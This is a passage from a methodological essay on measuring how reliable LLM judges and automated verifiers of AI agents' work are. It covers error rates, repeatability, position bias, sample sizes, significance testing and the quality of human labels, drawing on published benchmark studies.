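The most precise judge, a simple one built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the trajectories it accepted were failures. Its recall, the share of good trajectories that it accepted, was 83.1%. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall, so here too the stricter checker rejected more good trajectories. For example, one rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

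These precision figures aren't directly comparable with the Universal Verifier's false positive rates, because precision also depends on the share of trajectories that are good. In AgentRewardBench, that share is about 27%. If the test portion has the same mix, the GPT-4o judge accepted roughly 14% of the bad trajectories, even though about three in ten of all the trajectories it accepted were bad. The Universal Verifier's precision on its outside set was only about 63%, because good trajectories were rarer there. With the same error rates and AgentRewardBench's mix, its precision would be about 76%.

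Lù and colleagues also print cases, in which the judge makes mistakes. In one, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought the cereal. The paper sorts such mistakes into four types, and in the example of each type the judge accepts a failed trajectory. These examples explain well how a judge comes to believe an agent, but like the three rubric cases, they show only one direction of error. They don't show that the best judge also rejected 17% of the successful trajectories.

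The full data also show that the GPT-4o judge was more generous to some agents than to others, which no single case could show. On the WebArena tasks, the experts found that the agent built on GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time and the one built on Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The judge's figures were 50.0% and 52.6%, so it ranked the worse agent first. Its precision also varied with the type of task. It was 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic office software tasks, and 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where agents have to interpret images.

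### Later results

Judges have since passed 70%. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects several results on AgentRewardBench, some from its own tests and some from other papers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge from Lù and colleagues | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| World-State-Model, 7B | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% |
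| WebJudge, o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% |

All four later judges have higher precision but lower recall than the GPT-4o judge. WebJudge's precision is 12 points higher and its recall is 35 points lower. SeekJudge-9B, which Wan and colleagues built, comes closest to a real improvement, with precision about 4 points higher and recall about 4 points lower. It is also a small open model, which makes it far cheaper to run.

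SeekJudge-9B scores each trajectory, and its developers choose the threshold for acceptance but also report results at every other threshold. At the false positive rate of the World-State-Model, SeekJudge-9B would accept about 80% of the good trajectories instead of 72%. This comparison is fairer than one based on a single pair of error rates because it separates a judge's ability to distinguish good and bad work from how strict its developers chose to make it.

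The usual summary of such a curve is the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random good trajectory above a random bad one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. SeekJudge-9B scored 0.935 on AgentRewardBench. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports 0.933 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.918 for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning switched on. So recent models rank trajectories well. But when the judges that write out a verdict had to answer yes or no, their precision was 77% to 89% and their recall only 35% to 65%. Even the best of these models, which are much more capable than GPT-4o, reject at least a third of the good trajectories on this benchmark.

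CUAVerifierBench seems to have attracted less attention. Wan and colleagues list it among other benchmarks but give no scores on it. Independent results would be especially useful because the benchmark's creators also built the verifier that scored highest on it.

Fewer false positives don't always come with lower recall. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new verifier, which can inspect files and databases after the agent has finished, with a judge that has access only to the agent's recorded trajectory. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the verifier reduced the false positive rate from 27.9% to 13.9%, but recall also fell, from 75.0% to 71.3%. Part of that loss comes from trajectories on which the verifier gave no verdict, which the paper counts as rejections. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the false positive rate fell from 15.4% to 7.7% and recall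 rose from 69.7% to 87.9%.

In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of checking results. In one, a model writes a checking program once and developers reuse it. In the other, a model gives a fresh verdict each time. In their main test of reuse, with a small DeepSeek model, the programs accepted fewer failures than the fresh verdicts did (2.1% against 5.2%), but also fewer valid results (89.6% against 100%). With a larger DeepSeek model, the fresh verdicts accepted fewer failures and more valid results than the programs did.

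## What has to be sampled, and how much of it?

To find out whether judge A or judge B would make fewer mistakes for the clothing shop, someone has to run both on outputs that represent the shop's orders. How far they can trust the result depends on how they drew the outputs and how many they drew. It also depends on whether either judge changes its verdict when run again on the same output, which printed cases don't show.

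### The population and the sample

Every error rate is measured over a population of outputs. For the shop, this might be all the orders one agent attempted in November. A public benchmark is a different population, and even the ranking of judges can change from one benchmark to the next. In *Reliability without Validity*, a comparison of 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations labelled with human preferences. It came 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct.

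RuVerBench, from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), shows a milder version of this. Each of its 2,458 items has an AI system's output, one criterion, and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs in 1,615 items are research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and those in the other 843 are records of coding agents' work, which average 49,400. Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. GPT-5.4 came first on coding, with 89.4 out of 100, but fifth on research reports, with 91.4.

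Once the testers have chosen a population, the simplest sound method is to number its outputs and let a random number generator choose among them. They can also divide the population into strata, such as short and long trajectories, and draw at random within each. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) used strata to check a judge. It took 250 responses, 50 from each fifth of the score range, and had four models mark them. The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) of 0.87. Taking equal numbers ensures that rare scores get tested. But if most responses in the full set fall into one or two score bands, agreement across that set could well be lower, because the judges would have to make finer distinctions.

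### What a run of successes excludes

Suppose someone draws three orders at random and judge A is right about all of them. A judge with error rate e would get all three right with probability (1 − e)³. This is 5% when e is about 63%, so three successes rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 63%. For n successes in a row, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

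| Random outputs, all judged correctly | Error rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 63% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 30 | above 10% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 300 | above 1% |

None of these limits apply to hand-picked successes.

Only bad outputs count toward the false positive rate, which is the share of them that the judge accepts. If 2% of the shop's orders go wrong, 300 random orders contain about six bad ones. If a judge is right about all 300, we can be 95% confident that its overall error rate is below about 1%. But its false positive rate could still be as high as 39%, because that estimate rests on only six orders.

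Real tests usually contain a few errors, and with so few, the usual formula for the interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can be unreliable. The Universal Verifier accepted about 1 of 59 bad trajectories on its internal set, for which the formula gives −1.6% to 5%. An error rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low. If there are no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width. Wilson's interval avoids these problems by including every true rate that a standard test wouldn't reject. For 1 of 59, it gives the 0–9% reported earlier.

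### Rare failures

A random sample wastes most of its labels when failures are rare. If 2% of orders are bad, a random sample of 500 contains about ten bad ones. If the judge accepts one of those ten, the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from 2% to 40%.

Sometimes later events reveal the failures cheaply, for example when customers return jackets in the wrong size. The shop could then draw 250 bad orders and 250 good ones. If the judge accepts 25 of the bad orders, its false positive rate is again 10%, but now the interval runs only from 7% to 14%. (Customers may not notice or report every failure, so this rate applies to the kind that they do report.)

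Half the orders in the sample are now bad, compared with 2% of the shop's real orders. Suppose the judge also rejects 10 of the 250 good orders. In the sample, 225 of its 235 rejections are right, or 96%. Among 10,000 real orders, 200 are bad and the judge rejects 180 of them. It also rejects 4% of the 9,800 good ones, which is 392, so only 31% of its rejections are right. The two error rates carry over from the sample to real orders, but any measure that combines good and bad orders, such as the share of rejections that are right, has to be reweighted to the true base rate.

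More often, nobody knows which outputs are bad until someone labels them. Testers can then use the judge's verdicts as strata. They choose at random within each stratum and know each output's chance of being chosen, so this isn't hand-picking. Suppose judge A has rejected 500 of 10,000 orders and accepted 9,500, and experts label 250 from each group. They find 150 bad orders among the rejected and 5 among the accepted. Going by the raw counts, the judge seems to have accepted 5 of 155 bad orders, or 3%.

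But each labelled rejection represents 2 orders, and each labelled acceptance represents 38. The estimate for the whole stream is therefore 300 bad orders rejected and 190 accepted, a false positive rate of 39%. The 190 comes from just five accepted orders that the experts labelled bad, and the uncertainty in that count alone gives the rate a range of about 21% to 59%. Oversampling rejections is a good way to learn how often a rejection is right, but the experts have to label many accepted orders to learn how many failures the judge misses.

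### Two judges on the same outputs

In the earlier example of 500 outputs, A was right on 80% and B on 84%. A alone was right on 40 outputs, and B alone on 60. The difference in accuracy is (60 − 40)/500, or 4 points. Its standard error is √(60 + 40 − 20²/500)/500, or about 2 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points.

The exact McNemar test uses only the 100 discordant outputs. If the two judges were equally good, each of these outputs would be equally likely to go to A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40, in either direction, would have a probability of about 0.06. This is just above the customary threshold of 0.05, although the interval just excludes zero. The two can disagree slightly in borderline cases because the interval relies on a normal approximation and the test doesn't. The evidence that B is better is weak, and the data are about as compatible with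 an advantage of 8 points as with no advantage.

Testing both judges on the same outputs makes the comparison more precise. If the testers had given each judge a separate random set of 500 outputs, the same accuracies would have produced a wider interval, from −0.8 to 8.8 points, because one judge could have got easier outputs by luck.

If the true difference is 4 points and the judges disagree on 20% of outputs, a test needs about 980 outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 500 outputs, the chance is about 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, the test needs about 3,900.

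Labelling is the main expense, but comparing two accept-or-reject judges can avoid most of it. When both judges accept an output or both reject it, they are either both right or both wrong, so the output adds nothing to the difference between them. In the example, labels for the 100 disputed outputs would have given the same 4 points. With about 500 labels, the testers could run both judges on 2,500 outputs and label only those on which the judges disagree. If B were still 4 points ahead, the interval would shrink to between 2.3 and 5.7 points. This design doesn't reveal either judge's error rates, because it leaves out the outputs on which both are wrong. To estimate those rates, the testers could also label a small random sample of the outputs on which the judges agree.

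### A verdict is one draw

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a judge's verdict is one draw from the verdicts it might have given. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, warned that a single draw can mislead even when the settings make it repeatable. Researchers have since measured how often a judge's verdict changes from one draw to another.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. Its alpha across the runs was 0.56 on MT-Bench and 0.79 on the simpler task of deciding whether a summary was consistent with an article. The other two judges were less consistent on both tasks.

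In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each comparison far more often. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own most common verdict on that question. The median rate was 6% or lower for both judges, but the rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions and reached 56% on one. A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also declare a tie. On that question, the most common of the three verdicts came up in only 44% of trials.

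These figures are high for several reasons. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality and randomised their order between trials, so the 13.6% includes any effect of order. The trials also used the default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

So a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee a repeatable verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this on a larger scale, running four judges ten times each at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from users of a chatbot site, the judges compared the answers of ten models with those of a fixed rival, for a total of 5,000 comparisons. On average, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on 4.9% of the comparisons, and 12.5% of its verdicts changed at least once in the ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 differed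 between runs on only 0.13% of the comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5.2%. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, Sonnet differed on 9.7%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud servers group and route calculations, but didn't test this.

The figures from Ayyagari and Yagubyan measure different things. If a judge gives one verdict in 80% of runs and the other in 20%, Yagubyan's rate is 20%. Ayyagari's is the share of pairs of runs that differ, which is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%.

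More recent judges still vary between runs. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent 439 comparisons twice to each of five LLM judges released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judges repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts. On a second set, where both answers were correct but one was written more clearly, they repeated at least 97%.

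Many items can also be affected even when the average rate of inconsistency is low. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar looked for circular preferences, where a judge prefers the first summary to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of a judge's preferences were inconsistent in this way, but between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one circular preference.

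### Order and wording

When a judge compares two answers, their order can also affect its verdict. For one judge from 2024, Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the prompt unchanged did. The difference was 21 per 100 for another 2024 judge and at most 6 for the 2026 judges.

Subtracting the repetitions matters because a judge whose verdicts often vary on the same input will seem sensitive to order even if order has no effect on it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, when the answers were swapped. That figure includes any verdicts that would have changed without the swap. Yang and colleagues kept the temperature low, at 0.1, so order probably accounts for much of it.

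A judge can also be very repeatable and still prefer one position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Lukassen and colleagues found the same pattern in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Six of the eight models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the 439 comparisons, but the order of the answers biased all eight. Running such a judge 50 times in the same order would repeat the bias. Running it in both orders exposes the bias, and averaging the two probabilities removes it.

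In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 questions (72%), which the paper presents as a preference for the first answer. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A, so the figure may partly reflect self-preference, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

The wording of the prompt matters for every kind of judge, including one that checks a single order. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning as the first and ran each 20 times on ten of the questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

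Peng and colleagues tried two additions to their standard prompt, an instruction to accept equivalent wording and a strict one to demand explicit and complete evidence. Across six judges, the changes in balanced accuracy on coding ranged from −9.2 points for Kimi K2.6 to +11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, both with the strict instruction. On research reports, no change exceeded 4 points.

The largest of these changes are less certain than they look, because Peng and colleagues ran this test on only a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding items. If that fifth has the same mix as the whole, only about 29 of its items have unmet criteria, split over four equally weighted categories, so one changed verdict on such an item can move the overall score by nearly 2 points. The safest conclusion is that the same wording can help one judge and hurt another, so testers should settle on each judge's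 prompt before the comparison.

### A printed case may not recur

Suppose someone runs Gemini 2.5 Pro twice on Ayyagari's 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons and calls the first run "judge A" and the second "judge B". The two runs will give different verdicts on about 250 comparisons. If one of the two verdicts is right each time, each "judge" will be right and the other wrong about 125 times. Someone arguing for A could accurately report three cases where A was right and B was wrong, even though A and B are the same judge with the same settings. Where A and B differ, a third run would match A's verdict about as often as B's.

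Two judges that truly differ will also disagree because of that difference, but some of their disagreements still come from chance alone. Picking cases in which A is right and B is wrong therefore yields an unusually large share of unstable verdicts. Even when the verdicts are fairly stable, the published contrast reappears only if both judges repeat them. If A rejects the jacket order in 90% of runs and B accepts it in 80%, a reader who reruns both judges will see the same contrast only 72% of the time.

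Rerunning a case before printing it takes little compute and needs no new labels. If A rejects the jacket order in all ten runs, we can exclude a true acceptance rate above 26% for that order with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for ten random outputs without an error, but the result applies only to this one output, not to the judge's verdicts on other orders.

### More runs or more outputs?

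Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces the effect of chance. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and the majority of 11 trials matched it 95% of the time. For the questions with the least stable verdicts, even 15 trials reached only 90%. Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from the majority "incorrect", but nobody checked which answers were better, so these figures measure how quickly a judge's verdict stabilizes, not how often it is right.

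Where researchers did have human labels, voting helped only a little. In *Rating Roulette*, taking the majority of three runs raised Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes.

Repeating a judge's vote on the same case adds little information, because a judge tends to make the same mistakes every time. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two votes, the average of m votes contains about as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent votes. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes by Qwen3 judges on LLMBar. At 0.95, five votes contain about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. Accordingly, the smallest Qwen3 model improved only from 46.3% correct with one vote to 48.2% with five.

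Panels of different judges should do better if their errors differ. Peng and colleagues report that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. But accurate judges make few errors, so even a modest overlap can mean that the errors are related. If overlap means the proportion of two judges' combined errors that both make, independent errors would overlap by only about 4% at these judges' accuracy on research reports. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

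For a given number of judge calls, running the judge once on each of 1,000 outputs gives a more precise error rate than running it twice on each of 500. Ayyagari's results support this. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ten models on Arena-Hard, the order of six of the nine adjacent pairs was too uncertain to trust. Ayyagari then recalculated the uncertainty for a judge with no variation between runs, and the order of six pairs was still too uncertain. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty came from having only 500 prompts. Random variation in individual verdicts largely averaged out in the totals, and the same models made up the top three in all ten runs.

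If labels cost much more than judge calls, as they do for long trajectories, it is still worth running the judge a few times on each labelled output. The repeated runs also let testers separate the two sources of uncertainty.

### Outputs that belong together

The formula for correlated votes also applies to outputs. Suppose a test has 300 trajectories, made up of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. A judge that misunderstands one task may misjudge all ten attempts at it. If the correlation between errors on the same task is 0.2, the 300 trajectories provide as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107, independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if all 300 were independent will be about 40% too narrow.

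Many benchmarks have this structure. The 843 coding items in RuVerBench come from 210 tasks, or about four per task. If errors on items from the same task also had a correlation of 0.2, the 843 items would provide about as much information as 530 independent items.

The standard remedy is to resample whole tasks. This means drawing tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the outputs for each one, recalculating the difference between the judges, and repeating the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval. Lukassen and colleagues did this with their comparisons, some of which appeared in 12 altered versions. Ayyagari drew prompts first and then one of the ten runs for each prompt, so the interval covers chance variation in both prompts and runs. Both studies kept the paired results together.

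When a test has only a few tasks, even this method is unreliable. Adding new tasks helps much more than adding attempts at the same tasks, which does little.

### Many comparisons and a plan

Yang and colleagues tested whether newer or larger judges were more accurate. They compared each of four Qwen3 models with the next larger one, and each of four MiniMax releases with the next, on three sets of paired answers. With 18 exact McNemar tests, a false alarm is likely, as in the earlier example with 20 datasets.

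They therefore applied Holm's correction. The smallest of the 18 p-values has to be below 0.05/18, or 0.0028, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails. Two tests passed, both for the upgrade from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion one. On LLMBar, that upgrade raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. None of the nine MiniMax p-values was below 0.05 even before the correction. But neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points, and two of the three sets had fewer than 900 comparisons, so the tests could easily have missed real improvements of a point or two.

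Lukassen and colleagues ran many more tests and used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the effects a study reports. Since a very large test can detect effects too small to matter, they also call a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval lies above 5 wrong reactions per 100 prompts, beyond those due to chance.

No correction can account for tests that researchers ran and didn't report. They can avoid this problem by writing a plan before they see any results that specifies the population, the sample size, the exact version of each judge, the main measure and the test. They need to set the sample size in advance because stopping early distorts the result. If researchers test 500 outputs, check after every 50, and stop as soon as an ordinary test gives a p-value below 0.05, they will declare a winner between two equally good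 judges nearly one time in five.

The plan should also cover missing verdicts, which can be common. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, a program couldn't extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, mostly because the replies hit the length limit. Missing verdicts also affected an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which two judges debated before deciding. Debate seemed to raise accuracy by up to 32 points, but the software had recorded every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and hadn't kept the replies. Nobody could tell afterwards how much of the gain came from the debate, so Yang and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

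Predictions recorded in advance can be useful when they fail. *Reliability without Validity* listed seven hypotheses before testing the newest models. One was that three models designed to reason at length would all have a position bias below 0.05, but only one did. Another was that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench would lie within 5 points of each other, but they spanned 13.5 points. Without the list, the paper could have presented either result as expected.

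## Who decides whether the judge was right?

Every error rate and significance test so far depends on comparing the judge's verdicts with reference labels. If a label is wrong, a correct verdict can count as an error and an incorrect one as a success. The same problem applies to a single printed case.

### One solution, two labels

The third of Cobbe and colleagues' five samples reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. They list it as a false negative because their labels depend only on the final answer, but they also write that the verifier "correctly assigned a low score". If the labels depended on whether the whole solution is sound, the verifier would be right on three of the five samples instead of two.

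They had a practical reason for using final answers. Their training set had about 7,500 problems with 100 generated solutions each, and a program can check that many answers against a key with very little computation.

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of label matters. They had 18 experts give two labels to each of 2,530 solutions to university-level science and engineering problems. One label records whether the final answer is right, and the other whether the reasoning is sound as well. In 17% of solutions, the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed.

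In one illustration, a model has to find the area of a circle with a radius of 2. It mistakenly uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π, which is also the correct area. A model that checks only the answer accepts this solution, while one that also checks the reasoning rejects it. A simple matching program rejects it too, but only because the solution has "4pi" instead of "4π". That rejection still counts as correct under the stricter label, which requires the reasoning to be right as well as the answer.

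CompassVerifier-32B, a model built to check final answers, agreed with the experts' answer label 88.7% of the time but with the stricter label only 73.3% of the time. For GPT-5, with reasoning switched on and instructions to check both, the figures were 90.2% and 88.1%. The judges are nearly equal on the answer label, but GPT-5 leads by about 15 points on the stricter one. That lead would probably be smaller on ordinary solutions, because Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which another model gave inconsistent verdicts in eight attempts.

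### When the labels are disputed

Even when everyone agrees on the question, such as whether an agent completed its task, the labels can be wrong. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues relabelled 30 trajectories from AgentRewardBench that the benchmark's annotators had labelled successful, and judged 8 (27%) to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

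With only 30 trajectories, the 95% interval runs from 14% to 44%. The expert applied the guidelines that Rosset and colleagues wrote for their own verifier, so some of the eight may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight. The expert re-marked only successes, so couldn't have found any good trajectories that the benchmark had wrongly labelled as failures.

Still, if the sample is typical, a judge that followed the stricter guidelines perfectly would accept only about 73% of the benchmark's labelled successes. Recent models accepted between 35% and 65% of them when they had to answer yes or no, so some of their apparent mistakes may be correct rejections.

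Label errors distort a judge's measured false positive rate most when failures are rare. Suppose 200 of the clothing shop's 10,000 orders are bad. The labelers catch all 200 but also wrongly mark 1% of the good orders, or 98, as bad, so 298 orders are labeled bad. A perfect judge accepts the 98 mislabeled orders, so it appears to have a false positive rate of 33%.

In that example, the labels make the judge look worse than it is. They can also make it look better if the judge and the annotators make the same mistakes. If an annotator misses the wrong size in the jacket order, a judge that also misses it gets credit for a true positive, while a judge that notices it gets a false negative.

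### How far do people agree?

The usual check on human labels is to have two people mark the same outputs independently. For the outside set of CUAVerifierBench, two annotators decided whether the agent had succeeded on each of 103 tasks. They agreed on 79.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.57. Their kappa was only 0.45 on whether the agent had worked well, regardless of the outcome.

After the annotators saw the Universal Verifier's verdicts and could revise their own, their agreement on outcomes rose to 82.5%, but kappa fell to 0.53. The base-rate effect again explains the fall. The figures imply that the share of "success" judgments dropped from about 39% to 25%, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 53% to 63%.

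Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, based on its outcome kappa of 0.58 and the annotators' 0.53 to 0.57. But the verifier's kappa was measured against the revised labels. Against the annotators' original labels, it was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between the two annotators. The verifier even had an advantage in this comparison, because its kappa is measured against a majority label, which should be less noisy than one person's opinion.

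People can also disagree because nobody has told them clearly what to mark. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers use SummEval, a common benchmark for validating AI judges. It contains news summaries that people scored for fluency and other qualities. The original annotators saw five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Of three later papers that had models judge fluency, one used the original definition, one used its own and one gave none, and some also changed the scale. Even if a model's scores correlate with the human ones, the two may not measure the same quality. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that this correlation can look artificially high when the human annotators are very unsure.

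### Did the verifier correct the annotators or sway them?

The CUAVerifierBench annotators first judged each trajectory with the verifier's rubric but without its scores. Then they saw its verdict and scores, and recorded whether they agreed. They changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6%), 33 of them to agree with the verifier, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure. The verifier's kappa with the majority label rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

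Rosset and colleagues think this shows that their verifier detects failures that people miss, and they quote an annotator whose account of one task supports this. The agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator trusted the agent's choice because it had set the right filters, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car that was still visible in the results. Anyone can confirm this from the screenshot, so it doesn't matter that a model found it first.

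Another of the annotator's examples is less clear. An agent listed the services available at some UPS pick-up points, and the annotator gave it credit because they sounded like normal UPS services. The verifier flagged the list because no screenshot showed those services. After rechecking, the annotator agreed and decided to require more evidence, although the verifier hadn't shown that the list was false.

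Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an opinion one has just been given, could produce the same pattern of changes. Agreeing with a detailed critique takes less effort than refuting it. The verifier is also strict, so most of the arguments the annotators read were for failure, and nobody gave them an equally detailed case for success. When the verifier had overlooked a failure, the annotators had no new reason to look for it. The revised labels are therefore likely to keep the mistakes that the annotators shared with the verifier, which make the verifier look more accurate than it is.

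A randomised experiment could separate the two explanations. A panel of experts would first decide the outcome of each trajectory, with plenty of time and without seeing the verifier's rubric or verdict. Other annotators would then mark the trajectories and review them again under randomly assigned conditions. Some would get only more time, some would read a critique arguing for the panel's answer, and some would read an equally detailed critique arguing for the opposite answer.

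If critiques mainly help annotators notice what they missed, annotators will change their minds far more often when the critique is right than when it is wrong. They will follow both kinds about equally often if critiques mainly anchor them. The group that only got more time would show how many oversights people correct without a critique.

Without such an experiment, it is safer to measure the judge against labels that people gave before seeing its verdict, even though those labels contain more oversights. When the judge and a labeler disagree, testers can ask another expert to decide between their arguments without revealing which one came from the judge.

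### The Alternative Annotator Test

If people agree with each other only 80% of the time, demanding 100% agreement from a judge makes little sense. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose the more modest standard that the judge could replace one of the human annotators.

At least three people and the judge mark the same random sample of outputs, usually 50 to 100. The researcher sets one person aside and uses the others as the reference. For each output, the researcher compares the share of the others who agree with the person set aside with the share who agree with the judge. Whichever has the higher share gets a point, and if they tie, both do.

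Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla mark 100 of the shop's orders. On one order, Anna, Ben and the judge accept, and Carla rejects. If we set Carla aside, Anna and Ben both agree with the judge and not with Carla, so only the judge gets a point. If we set Anna aside instead, Ben agrees with both Anna and the judge, and Carla agrees with neither, so Anna and the judge tie and each get a point.

Suppose Anna gets 94 points and the judge gets 90 in their comparison over all 100 orders. Anna is ahead by 0.04 points per order. Because a judge is cheaper than a person, the test gives it a margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test then determines whether Anna's lead is significantly smaller than ε.

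In this example, the standard error of the lead is also 0.04. With ε at 0.2, Anna's lead is four standard errors below the margin, so the judge "wins" against her. With ε at 0.1, it is only 1.5 standard errors below, too few to be significant. The researcher repeats the comparison for Ben and Carla and corrects for having run three tests. If the judge wins against at least half of the annotators, it passes.

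Passing is therefore evidence that, on outputs like these, the judge is close enough to this group of annotators to justify using it in place of one of them, given what it saves. It doesn't show that the judge is as good as they are, because with a margin of 0.2 it can pass while doing slightly worse than every one of them.

This conclusion also depends on who the annotators are. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately recruit weak annotators to help a judge pass, so they want researchers to describe their annotators and report how well the annotators agree with each other.

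The test also treats the annotators' collective opinion as the best available approximation of the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a fixed set of answers, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets the highest possible score. A judge that finds an error everyone else missed can only lose points for it. The Universal Verifier could lose points for noticing that the image-captioning figure was wrong if the annotators had missed the error.

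The test can also pass a judge that misses every rare failure. Suppose all three people agree that 98 of the 100 orders are good and 2 are bad. A judge that accepts everything scores 98 against each person's 100, and it passes easily even with ε at 0.1. The ordinary version of the test doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which anyone testing a judge on the shop's orders would need.

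In the paper's own experiments, which used models from 2024, at least one judge passed on nine of ten datasets with some prompting method. But results varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour, while the models struggled with questions about shape.

### A version for changing groups of annotators

Large labelling projects often have different people label different outputs, so researchers can't leave out one person's labels across the whole sample. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers, instead resamples the outputs, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's. It repeats this many times and compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the judge.

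By default, the judge may increase disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, by at most a tenth. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. If people agree perfectly, alpha may not fall at all, and the judge that accepts everything fails.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard way of prompting, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Taking the best of up to five ways of prompting for each judge raises the count to 95, but also gives each judge more chances to pass by luck on the same data.

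One image dataset, CIFAR-10H, has separate reference labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the judges that passed were also accurate. The average person was 94% accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is encouraging, though sorting pictures into ten categories is much simpler than deciding whether an agent finished a long task.

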